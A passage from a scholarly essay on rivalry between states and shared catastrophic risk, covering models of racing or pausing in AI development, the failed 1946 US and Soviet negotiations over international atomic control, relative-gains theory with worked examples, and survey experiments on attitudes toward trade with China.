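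The finding that a state might pause even against a racing rival relies on an unusual meaning of "pause". In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a paused state can still win. Between equals, under the conditions in the first row, it beats a racing rival about 18 percent of the time, in the cases where its caution prevents a catastrophe. A state that had really stopped work could not win. Setting its chance of winning to zero in their formulas makes racing the best response to a racing rival, however bad a catastrophe would be, provided that winning brings some advantage. Abraham and colleagues found the same. A true moratorium therefore still depends on confidence that the rival will stop, and on some means of checking.

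In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single-round game each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" make the competition worse. However, dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

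These models identify what leaders would have to believe for restraint to be worthwhile, but not whether they believe it. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of the risk, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as known. Both works list differing beliefs as a topic for later research. This is a serious gap for the claim about rivalry, because a government alarmed by the hazard may still race if it thinks its rival is not alarmed.

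### When the rival really is aggressive

Distrust is sometimes correct. British leaders in the 1930s, who partly blamed the First World War on needless hostility, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judges that their policy was well suited to a Germany content with the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to the Germany they faced. Where one state wants to expand, the conflict is real and there is no security dilemma to resolve. Rivalry may still lead states to neglect the shared danger, but reassurance would be the wrong remedy.

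In the worked example, an expansionist state might value arming against a restrained rival at 12 instead of 8. It would then arm whatever it expected the rival to do. A severe enough catastrophe changes this calculation, though not always in favor of peace. If the catastrophe lowers the value of mutual arming to −8, the state does better to restrain itself when it thinks its rival is less than 80 percent likely to do the same, and to arm when that chance is higher. The game is now Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it won't back down. Fear of ruin makes threats more useful, and each side has more reason to pressure a rival known to be cautious.

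Frightened states and greedy ones both arm, so outsiders often cannot tell which kind they face. This also complicates any account of Soviet and American distrust in 1946. Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, conclude that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, which Yoder and Haynes describe as a recipe for conflict even between peaceful states. In the original stag hunt, assuming the worst means setting *p* to 0, and a state that does so will arm as long as mutual arming has any positive value. But a government that also assumed the worst about the shared danger would put that value at 0 or less and have no reason to arm. Worst-case thinking therefore leads to a race only when leaders apply it to the rival and not to the shared danger.

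## The failure of international atomic control, 1945 to 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority to own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. The Soviet Union responded by proposing a treaty to ban the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. Neither proposal took effect, and by 1949 both countries had the bomb. This case is the main evidence for the claim that great-power rivalry turns threats to human survival into questions of national security, because officials called the bomb a danger to civilization while they bargained over who would give up what, and in what order.

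### From Hiroshima to the United Nations

Harry Truman feared the atomic bomb before he used it, writing in his journal after the first test that it "may be the fire destruction prophesied in the Euphrates Valley Era" (Truman, 1945). He also saw promise in atomic energy, and that October his *Special Message to the Congress on Atomic Energy* suggested that it might one day prove more revolutionary than the wheel.

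On 15 November 1945, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. They gave three reasons: atomic weapons had given mankind a previously unknown means of destruction, there was no adequate defence against them, and no country could keep a monopoly. Only the first reason is about humanity. The other two would persuade even a government that cared only about its own country, so American support for control at this stage is weak evidence that the United States had come to see the bomb mainly as a threat to humanity rather than a question of national security.

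The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945 and agreed to ask the United Nations for an atomic energy commission. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet officials put the subject last on a long agenda and surprised the Americans by accepting their text with one change, which made the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. Moscow had a veto there, whereas the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members were closer to Washington. The Assembly created the commission on 24 January 1946 and told it to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, with safeguards to protect "complying States" from those that cheated.

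Truman was unhappy with the Moscow meeting. In his *Letter from Harry S. Truman to James Byrnes* (1946), he complained that his Secretary of State had not kept him informed. He also called Romania and Bulgaria police states and wanted a vigorous protest over Soviet conduct in Iran. His distrust of Moscow therefore predated the American plan for atomic control and had sources outside atomic energy. This fits the first link of the causal chain, from rivalry to distrust.

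American commanders also supported international control for national reasons. In *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946), the Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned that atomic weapons worked best against countries with centralized industry, and that the United States, as such a country, should take the lead in controlling them. They expected an arms race if control failed, but advised that progress "should not be hurried" and that Washington should share no specialized technology until it had satisfactory safeguards. They thought another great power would need five to seven years to make atomic explosives with foreign help with equipment, and fifteen to twenty without it. Officials who expected a long monopoly had less reason to hurry, however serious they thought the eventual danger was. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about three and a half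 years after the Joint Chiefs' paper.

### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study the controls "necessary to protect this Government". The committee passed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, with Oppenheimer as their physicist. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, set out their plan.

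The consultants first looked for a workable system of inspection, but gave up on it as the main safeguard. Producing fuel for power and producing material for bombs involve much the same steps, so a treaty that allowed one and banned the other would depend on good faith. One plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Governments that suspected others of cheating would also have a reason to cheat themselves. The consultants wrote that the "heart of the difficulty" was national rivalry in work that a government could easily convert to weapons.

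The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed placing the work needed to make atomic bombs under an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would control uranium mining, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power with "denatured" fuel, which they could not readily use in a bomb without difficult reprocessing. Nobody would have to determine the purpose of a national uranium mine, because opening one would itself be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have warning and could use the plants on their own territory.

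The plan was meant to reduce how much states had to trust one another to show restraint, since a state betrayed under it would find out early enough to respond. But it could offer this protection only once it was working. During the transition, which would last years, the United States would hold the bombs and most of the plants while other countries opened their territory to the Authority.

Barnard and colleagues wanted to protect both humanity and the United States. They wrote of "protecting mankind from the evils of atomic warfare", and they assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the country would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Their concern for humanity seems to have affected the plan's design. The Joint Chiefs, reasoning from national security, could see no realistic system of control and thought the final solution was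 a world state that nobody could yet create. Barnard and colleagues treated rivalry itself as part of the hazard and devised a system of control that stopped short of world government. Their greater technical knowledge may explain this difference just as well as their framing does.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report left open when the United States would stop making atomic bombs. Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that the plan did not require a halt at the outset, and that the timing was a matter of "the highest policy affecting our security". The committee also estimated that the first disclosures of information under the plan might save as much as one year for a capable country that could otherwise build atomic weapons in five.

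### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the plan. According to an account by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests and would not give up the stockpile without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

Baruch asked senior commanders for advice. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, replied that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective". He wanted punishment to follow automatically from a majority vote of the Security Council, with no veto.

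On 14 June 1946 Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, told the UN commission that it had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction". He kept the international authority but loosened ownership to "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. His main additions concerned enforcement. The treaty would list crimes, such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and set immediate and certain penalties. No great power could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be too little time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

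The Department of Energy historians write that Acheson's group left out enforcement terms because they would suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Some officials still held that view after Baruch's speech. Doyle (1946), a State Department aide, wrote in a memorandum to Acheson that it was unwise to move on to enforcement before the commission had explored what an authority would do.

The ban on vetoes probably protected the United States less than Baruch supposed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already observed that if a great power broke the rules and vetoed sanctions, the other countries would have to agree among themselves on a response. They could do that without a Security Council vote, and a vote could not make an unwilling country fight. Leahy would reply that even an aggressive government would be deterred if it knew for certain that retaliation was already legally authorized. Even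 so, the provision would have required Moscow to give up its main protection in an organization where it was heavily outnumbered.

Baruch's speech used the language of human survival, but this did not change the answer to the central question of when America would give up its bombs. Leahy wrote as an officer whose "principal interest" was national defence, while Baruch addressed his listeners as fellow citizens of the world. Both gave nearly the same answer, that America would give up its bombs after the controls were working.

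### Who would disarm first

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a draft international convention to prohibit the production and use of weapons based on atomic energy. The two proposals called for the same steps in the opposite order.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Agree on a charter and bring uranium and thorium under the Authority | Sign a treaty banning the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
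| Existing bombs | The United States stops production and disposes of its bombs once controls and penalties are in operation | Every country destroys its stocks within three months |
| Checking | The Authority runs dangerous plants and inspects other activities | Governments consider measures after the ban is in force |
| Punishment | Immediate, with no veto | The Security Council keeps its veto |
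| Who is exposed first | The Soviet Union | The United States |

The American plan put inspection before disarmament, so surveyors would search Soviet territory for uranium while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, without knowing whether anyone else was building them. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" on those terms. Each proposal made sense to a government that trusted itself and doubted the other.

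A compromise might have had the United States halt production while the Authority began its first surveys. The consultants left room for this in their plan because they thought the timing could affect whether other countries accepted control but not whether it would work. Baruch's terms required controls to be in operation before the halt. In October his aide Franklin Lindsay concluded that stopping production would "in no way" induce Moscow to accept inspection. According to the Department of Energy, American officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of the steps.

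### What each government feared

Soviet officials feared that international control would make the American atomic monopoly permanent. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping that monopoly, and warned that atomic bombs on one side might meet atomic bombs on the other, "and perhaps something else". They had reason to doubt that an international authority would be neutral. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, relayed a Soviet press report by telegram that Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, China and Mexico had all announced their approval of Baruch's proposals on 19 June. Together with the United States, those six made up a majority of the twelve-member commission. Hobson and Corry's warning that a dominant group of states can pursue its own interests in humanity's name describes fairly well how the plan must have looked from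 Moscow.

The Soviet government also feared inspection. Molotov's colleague A. A. Sobolev told Lindsay privately that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Inspectors would also have found its secret weapons programme.

Americans feared cheating and the loss of secrets before they had any protection in return. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that even inspection that was 99 percent effective would be "no guarantee", and that a government could divert small amounts of material over a long period. They opposed letting many scientists with detailed knowledge travel on exchanges, since what those people knew could speed up a foreign programme. They also disliked inspection at home, because they thought admitting inspectors "of alien allegiance" to American plants would violate existing ideas about patents and commercial secrecy.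 They doubted that any great power would trust foreign inspectors' reports. Soviet resistance to inspection was stronger, but both sides wanted to keep outsiders away from sensitive plants.

### The autumn talks and the vote

Soviet policy moved slightly toward accepting inspection in the autumn of 1946. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, the historian David Holloway traces the change through cables between Molotov and Stalin. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". In early November Stalin approved Molotov's proposal to call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

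It is hard to tell what this offer was worth. Skobel'tsyn's complaint was partly about appearances, and Molotov raised the matter because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing control. Keeping control within the Security Council system also preserved Moscow's veto. Sobolev had made his private remark to Lindsay only weeks earlier. Still, the cables count against the Department of Energy historians' judgment that neither side showed "the least inclination" to alter its stated position.

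The Americans were preparing for a decision. Lindsay's *Conversation with Dean Acheson* (1946), a note of a meeting on 8 November, records that Acheson agreed there was no advantage in taking the easy questions first. Less than two weeks later, Ambassador Smith asked to see Stalin about atomic control and said it was very important to Truman. Dekanozov (1946), the Soviet official who received him, replied that Stalin was on vacation.

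Baruch submitted his text for the commission's report on 5 December. Gromyko (1946) told Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* that the report was due at the Security Council on 31 December. The commission voted on 30 December, although the Department of Energy dates the vote to the 31st. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Truman (1947), accepting Baruch's resignation, called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal".

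The vote had little effect, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the commission admitted a stalemate in its third report in May 1948 and that the talks stopped in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

### Had the leaders already decided?

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and said that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Holloway quotes this to support his view that Stalin followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking agreement possible, or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and a reasoned counterproposal served that purpose whether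 or not anyone accepted it.

Gromyko's recollection dates from long after the events, and it combines two different explanations. If Stalin wanted a bomb because he was sure Truman would keep the American one, distrust explains the decision, and a believable American offer might in principle have changed it. Better terms would have made no difference if he wanted a bomb for power or prestige, whatever Truman did. The timing suggests that rivalry played some part, because Stalin ordered the crash effort in the month the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it doesn't show that he would have stopped if Washington had disarmed.

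Truman is harder to read because he was half persuaded of the need for international control. He believed in the danger enough to offer, eventually, to end the American monopoly, but not enough to accept a period of weakness first. He wanted to be sure that nobody else could arm, a much higher standard than the two-thirds confidence that made restraint worthwhile in the earlier example. A leader might demand near-certainty because he thinks his rival is treacherous or because he thinks an arms race would be survivable. Truman's complaints about Romania, Bulgaria and Iran support the first explanation, but the second could also be true, and his refusal would have looked the same.

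Another possibility is that Baruch's terms were never meant to succeed. When the Soviet Union refused them, the United States kept its bombs and had a ten-to-nothing vote in its favour. Leahy's conditions would have preserved the American monopoly for years, and Baruch held to his position on the veto, the term Moscow was least likely to accept.

The private documents suggest that American officials were less calculating. The Joint Chiefs wrote in a top secret paper, where they had no reason to impress foreign governments, that the United States had an interest in controlling atomic weapons before others built them. Baruch's aide Lindsay was discouraged after his talk with Sobolev, which would be odd if Baruch had hoped for a refusal. American officials probably wanted an agreement on their own terms but were willing to go without one.

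### Whether there was a missed chance

Arguments that the United States and the Soviet Union missed a chance to control atomic weapons usually begin with the weeks after Hiroshima. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his mind about the bomb and joined Acheson in seeking international control of all future atomic weapons. Chace (1996) argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that if Washington had followed their approach, the two countries "might well have reached an agreement" that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. In his account, Cold War politics defeated a plan that depended on the two countries' cooperation.

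Chace's claim is about checking the spread of weapons, a more modest aim than abolishing them. Its weakness is timing, because Stalin began his crash programme in the same month as the bombings. By that autumn, the United States would have had to persuade him to stop work already under way. An early and friendly approach might have made that easier than Baruch's speech did, but nothing in Stalin's cables of late 1946 shows that he was willing to give up the programme in return for better terms.

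Wu gives some support to each side. She thinks it is clear why talks held during the division of Europe, the Greek civil war and the Berlin blockade produced nothing useful. But she faults American diplomats for relying too much on a technical plan and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. If she is right, better diplomacy could have improved the chance of agreement without making it likely.

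The Department of Energy historians think there was no real negotiation to rescue, and call it "a debate in name only". Holloway's reading of the Soviet cables supports this view. Oppenheimer, who had helped design the plan, had reached a similar view by April 1947. In a letter that Ozga (2001) quotes in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, he wrote that control would either change relations between the powers "in a most profound way" or prove impossible. This was a bleak conclusion, because it made better relations part of what control required.

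The evidence favours the sceptics about the plan proposed in 1946, but it is weaker as a case against a smaller agreement. Ozga shows that governments later settled for a system of inspection that left atomic energy in national hands, the kind of arrangement the consultants had rejected. Officials knew its weaknesses and decided that imperfect control was better than none. The system didn't abolish anyone's arsenal, but it shows that rivals could accept some control when they had to give up less.

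### What the case can show about cause

Distrust explains well what the two governments argued about. Their dispute over the order of disarmament, their different views of the veto and their caution about secrets all follow from doubt that the other side would keep its word. The consultants' plan might have reduced the need for trust once it was running, but the two sides would still have needed to trust each other during the years of transition, and their dispute over which side would give up its protection first was about those years.

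Distrust explains the failure itself less well, because other causes could have produced it. No American terms would have worked if Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and a cooperative Stalin might still have refused the bargain if Truman would not risk even a short period without one. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace the same failure to a system of states built on the assumption that humanity's time is unlimited, an explanation that requires no special hostility between the two countries. Historians cannot test which of these causes mattered by removing them one at a time.

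The contest Sears describes, between treating the bomb as a threat to humanity and treating it as a matter of national security, is visible mainly in Washington. The humanity framing helped lead American officials to propose an ambitious plan, while the national framing largely determined when the United States would disarm and how violators would be punished. There is little sign of such a contest in Moscow, where Stalin seems never to have seriously considered international control. Rivalry may explain why he wanted the bomb, but if so, it did not first have to overcome a concern for humanity.

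Truman's government did not offer to stop making bombs at the start of the talks, so the case leaves open whether Stalin was committed to the bomb whatever Washington did or whether distrust was the main obstacle. A Soviet refusal of such an offer would have strengthened the first explanation, while a serious response would have supported the second.

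## Fear that a rival will gain more from an agreement

Even if Washington and Moscow had trusted each other to keep their promises in 1946, international control of atomic weapons would have shifted power between them. The United States would have given up the only atomic bombs in existence, while the Soviet Union would have given up the chance to build its own. A state's relative gain is what it gains from an agreement compared with what its rival gains. Fear that a rival will gain more is a separate obstacle from distrust of its motives, because it can block a deal that both sides intend to honour.

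Kenneth Waltz, whose work defined structural realism, traced this fear to the absence of any authority above states. A state that gains more from an agreement may later use its advantage to harm its partner. Waltz wrote in 1959 that "relative gain is more important than absolute gain", which *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek, 2022) quotes as the standard realist view.

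Joseph Grieco used the idea against liberal scholars, among them Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod, who argued that institutions can help self-interested states cooperate by making cheating harder. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), he replied that they had misunderstood how anarchy affects states. He called states "defensive positionalists". Lieshout (1992) quotes him in *Neo-institutional realism* as saying that their fundamental goal is to keep others from advancing in relative capabilities, and that a state will turn down large gains if it expects its partners' gains to be even larger.

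### Grieco's formula

Grieco put the argument into a formula for what a deal is worth to a state. Orgland (2020), in *Understanding the problem of relative gains in international climate change negotiations*, a master's thesis, gives it in its simplest notation:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much the state is bothered by a gap between the two payoffs. Grieco held that *k* varies with the relationship but is always above zero, even between allies.

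Suppose a deal gives state A 5 and state B 8, and *k* is 2. A values the deal at 5 − 2(8 − 5) = −1, and refuses it if it values having no deal at 0. If *k* is 1, the same deal is worth 2 to A, which accepts. Grieco writes that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, but under the formula it can accept some of these deals. Lieshout noticed this and gave the example of a state that gets 25 while its partner gets 60. If *k* is 0.7, the state should accept, since the deal is still worth 0.5 to it. The formula's predictions about unequal deals depend heavily on *k*, which nobody can observe directly, and inferring a high *k* from a refusal would be circular.

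The formula also implies that a small payment from B can save the deal. B values the original deal at 8 − 2(5 − 8) = 14, so it would lose a lot if A walked away. If B gives A 0.2, A gets 5.2 and B gets 7.8. A then values the deal at exactly zero and no longer has a reason to refuse. When both sides have the same *k*, the two gap terms cancel and the two valuations always add up to the total gain, here 13. Concern about relative gains can therefore prevent a profitable deal between such states only if something stops them from dividing the proceeds. For example, a monopoly on a weapon is hard to divide, and a legislature may refuse to pay a rival.

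When states are dividing something fixed, there is no real distinction between absolute and relative gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) makes this argument about a dispute between China and India, in which whatever China keeps is something India wanted and did not get. Removing a shared danger is different because both sides can gain.

### What a shared danger changes

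Lieshout's main objection was that Grieco ignored what happens to a state if it refuses an agreement. He wrote that a state may loathe that its ally will gain more from an alliance, but join anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same argument can apply when the common threat is a catastrophe.

Suppose that refusing the deal adds a chance *q* of a disaster in which A and B each lose 20. Because the losses are equal, neither gains on the other, and refusal is worth −20*q* to A. The deal is worth −1, so A accepts if 20*q* is at least 1, or *q* is at least 5 percent. The table varies this example, keeping *k* at 2.

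| Situation | Value of the deal to A | Value of the disaster to A | A accepts if *q* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disaster costs each side 20 | −1 | −20 | 5% |
| It costs A 20 and B 10 | −1 | −40 | 2.5% |
| It costs A 20 and B 28 | −1 | −4 | 25% |
| It costs A 20 and B 30 | −1 | 0 | A never accepts |
| It costs each side 20; the deal makes each safer by 5, but A gives up a weapon worth 4 to it | −7 | −20 | 35% |

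The fear that a rival will gain more therefore blocks action on a common catastrophe mainly when leaders think the danger is unlikely, expect it to hurt the rival more, or would have to give up something of military value to reduce it. In the last row, which resembles the American position in 1946, the required level of alarm rises from 5 percent to 35 percent.

In the fourth row, A would accept a loss of 20 because B loses 30. A government might reason this way about a war that it expected to weaken its enemy more than itself. It could hardly do so about extinction, which would destroy both sides equally and leave nobody to exploit an advantage. Concern about relative gains is therefore a weak explanation for inaction on a danger that leaders believe could kill everyone. It explains inaction much better when leaders put *q* at 3 percent while their scientists put it at 10, but then the leaders'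 doubt about the danger explains at least as much as their fear of the rival.

### Whether a gain can become force

Robert Powell's 1991 model avoids having to explain why *k* should be 2 rather than 0.2, because it doesn't use *k*. The states in his model care only about their own absolute gains, but either can later use what it has gained to attack the other. If war would do little enough damage to the attacker to be worth fighting, an unequal gain today threatens the absolute welfare of the state that gains less, so that state refuses the deal. If war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, the same two states, with the same aims, will cooperate, because the gap no longer threatens either of them. Concern for relative gains therefore results from the states' circumstances, specifically whether a state can use its gains to attack without suffering too much damage itself.

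If Powell is right, two states that can destroy each other in retaliation should worry less about modest differences in wealth. They should still worry about gains that might protect one side from retaliation, such as a working missile defence or a way to find submarines. On this view, states most fear a rival's gains in technologies that promise a decisive military advantage, and some of those technologies are also among the most dangerous to everyone.

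Trade between states partly fits Powell's account. Yeung and Quek cite research by Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, who found free trade more common within military alliances than across them, as one would expect if governments worry about enriching a possible enemy. But Yeung and Quek also cite Michael Mastanduno, who saw "clear signs" of relative-gains seeking in America's turn toward protectionism toward Japan in the late 1980s, even though Japan was an ally that nobody in Washington expected to fight.

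### Adding more states

Duncan Snidal argued, also in 1991, that the problem fades as the number of states grows. If A and B are the only states, A cannot make up elsewhere for falling behind B, but if there are others, A may fall behind B and still pull ahead of every state outside the agreement.

If A in the earlier example compares itself with the average of all other states, adding one outsider that gets nothing from the deal lowers that average to 4. A then values the deal at 5 − 2(4 − 5) = 7 instead of −1. With three outsiders, the average falls to 2 and the value rises to 11.

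This is less reassuring for great powers than it seems. A government preoccupied with one rival compares itself with that rival, not with an average of other states. The example also assumes that outsiders get nothing, which is roughly true of a trade agreement but false of an agreement to protect the atmosphere. If every outsider also gains 8 without contributing, the average stays at 8 and A's valuation stays at −1, however many outsiders there are. A research summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded projects, argues more generally that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods when many states are involved. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, criticizes the result on other grounds, contending that it rests on two implicit and inaccurate assumptions.

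### Free-riding without rivalry

Agreements to protect the atmosphere also face the problem of free-riding, in which a state enjoys a benefit that others pay for. This problem arises even without rivalry. Imagine ten friendly countries, none of which minds how well the others do, so that *k* is 0. Cutting pollution costs a country 6 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each ends up with 10 − 6 = 4. But if one country doesn't cut and the other nine do, it gets 9. Each country therefore has a reason not to cut, and if none does, they all get 0.

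Rivalry makes this temptation stronger. If *k* is again 2 and each country compares itself with the average of the rest, joining the cuts is still worth 4, since everyone does equally well. Holding back while the others cut is now worth 9 − 2(3 − 9) = 21, because the shirker has 9 while the others have only 3 each. The reward for shirking therefore rises from 5 to 17. But countries already had a reason to shirk when the reward was 5, so the failure of an agreement among rivals does not prove that rivalry caused it.

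The two motives lead to different choices when a treaty can be enforced. A free-rider will sign a treaty that binds everybody if it ends up better off than with no treaty. A state that fears relative gains may reject the same treaty, even with perfect enforcement, because its rival gains more from it. The number of countries also affects the two problems differently. Snidal argues that cooperation is easier in a larger group when states fear relative gains, whereas *A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through an agreement that enforces itself. Depending on the problem, that number may be below three or as high as 200, but an agreement can hold 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperating are themselves small.

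In real decisions, these motives are usually hard to separate. Biniaz's *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?* describes a resolution that the US Senate passed 95 to 0 in 1997, while governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The resolution opposed binding commitments for developed countries unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. Senators could have voted for it because they feared that Chinese industry would pull ahead, or because they thought American cuts were pointless while other countries kept polluting, and the vote alone doesn't show which.

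Some economists doubt that free-riding explains much here. An LSE commentary published before the 2015 Paris climate conference called the belief that cutting emissions costs a lot for minimal gain flawed. If the commentary is right, many governments have failed to take steps that would have benefited them anyway, and neither free-riding nor concern about relative gains explains that very well.

### Climate, ozone and trade compared

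In a 2006 article on how much relative gains explain about cooperation, Frank Grundig compared climate change, ozone depletion and international trade. The comparison is useful because the three differ in whether a state can benefit without taking part. Members of a trade agreement can deny outsiders its lower tariffs, but nobody can stop an outsider from benefiting from a thicker ozone layer or a cooler climate.

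States have cooperated extensively on trade and ozone, but much less on climate. Concern about relative gains would predict the difference between trade and climate, because Snidal's reassuring result holds only when outsiders are excluded from the gains. But free-riding would predict it too. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, start from the premise that cooperation on trade is less vulnerable to free-riding than cooperation on a global public good such as climate protection.

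Both explanations have trouble accounting for the success of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone. Outsiders can share in the benefits of protecting the ozone layer as easily as those of a stable climate, and the same great powers had to agree. The most likely reason the protocol succeeded is that replacing a few families of chemicals cost far less than replacing fossil fuels. It also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them something to lose. Trade restrictions may not work as well for other problems. Barrett and Dannenberg find that, in theory, tying trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game with an unreliable outcome. In their laboratory experiments, it could help or hurt depending on how much was at stake in trade.

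Orgland explains the difficulties of climate cooperation in terms of relative gains. Orgland attributes them to treaties that required rich countries to cut emissions and transfer money while requiring much less of developing ones, and expects the problem to grow when no single power dominates. The timing of two agreements is hard to reconcile with that prediction. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol while there were still two superpowers, even though, as Orgland notes, it already had developed countries taking the lead. The United States refused to ratify Kyoto when it had no serious rival.

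### What Americans and Chinese think of unequal gains

Researchers can vary one thing at a time in an experiment, but not in diplomatic history. Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans online in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some read that a plan to remove limits on imports would benefit both countries, and half of this group also read that the foreigners would gain significantly more than Americans. They then rated the plan from 0 to 6.

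| Plan and trade partner | Basic description | With the extra information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits, both gain: China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits, both gain: unnamed country | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits, foreigners lose: China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits, foreigners lose: unnamed country | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

In the top half, support fell when the deal gave the other country more, and it fell further when that country was China. The smaller drop, for the unnamed country, could be chance. Average support for a deal that favoured China still stayed above the midpoint of 3.

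The bottom half tests the other side of Grieco's formula. Here respondents were also told that foreigners would lose more than Americans gained, which widens the gap in America's favour. By the formula, support should have risen, but it fell, even with China as the target. Yeung and Quek attribute this to a reluctance to hurt other people. Grieco's word "defensive" describes these respondents better than his formula does, since they disliked falling behind but did not want to get ahead at someone else's expense.

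Earlier experiments that Yeung and Quek review had mixed results. David Rousseau asked Americans about a deal with small gains for the United States and major gains for its partner. They were more willing to accept it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Fear of attack does not seem to explain these answers, because it should have made Americans warier of Russia, which has a nuclear arsenal, than of Japan, whose car industry competes with America's.

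In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel surveys of 1,900 people in the United States and 2,494 in China in the winter of 2020–21. All respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement. In each country, three randomly chosen groups also saw a forecast of economic output to 2030 in which their own country either rose or declined relative to the partner. A fourth group saw no forecast. Respondents rated the agreement from −2 to 2.

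Among Americans, average support for cooperation was 0.7 with no forecast, 0.4 when the United States was forecast to lose ground to an unnamed country, and 0.1 when it was forecast to lose ground to China. Among Chinese respondents, support fell from 0.8 to 0.7 when China was forecast to decline. A forecast of rising power had no significant effect in either country when the partner was unnamed. *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024), the published version, also concludes that citizens of a rising power support cooperation more than citizens of a declining one.

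Nguyen and colleagues report an 86 percent drop among Americans when China was named, which sounds more dramatic than it is. The drop was 0.6 points on a scale four points wide, and it would be 16 percent if the same answers were numbered from 1 to 5. The researchers also left out people who answered "don't know", who made up 27 percent of the Americans and 8 percent of the Chinese.

In the most telling result, which the researchers did not predict, Chinese respondents who read that China was overtaking the United States supported the agreement 28 percent less, by the same measure, than those who saw no forecast. Fear of decline cannot be the reason, since they had read that their country was rising. The rival's name seems to have been enough to lower support. The name mattered to Americans too. Among those who read that their country was declining, support was 0.3 points lower when the partner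 was China than when it was unnamed, which is half of the total drop.

Nguyen and colleagues varied which country was gaining power but did not specify which would gain more from the agreement, so their test of relative gains is indirect. They had tried out a version about military power but dropped it to keep the groups large. Both teams asked ordinary citizens about trade, where rejecting a deal forfeits some prosperity but does not make a disaster more likely. In terms of the worked example, they measured attitudes with *q* set at zero, where Grieco's fear can have the most effect.

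## Official secrecy and the loss of public debate

Citizens can weigh a shared danger against a rival's gains only if they know about the danger. Governments often classify that information because a rival could use it. Then only people with clearance can discuss it, and most of them work on national defence. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger to humanity is, and the insiders who understand it are not allowed to tell them. An objection made on humanity's behalf can fail without anyone answering it, because the few people allowed to hear it are responsible for the safety of one country.

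### Restricted data

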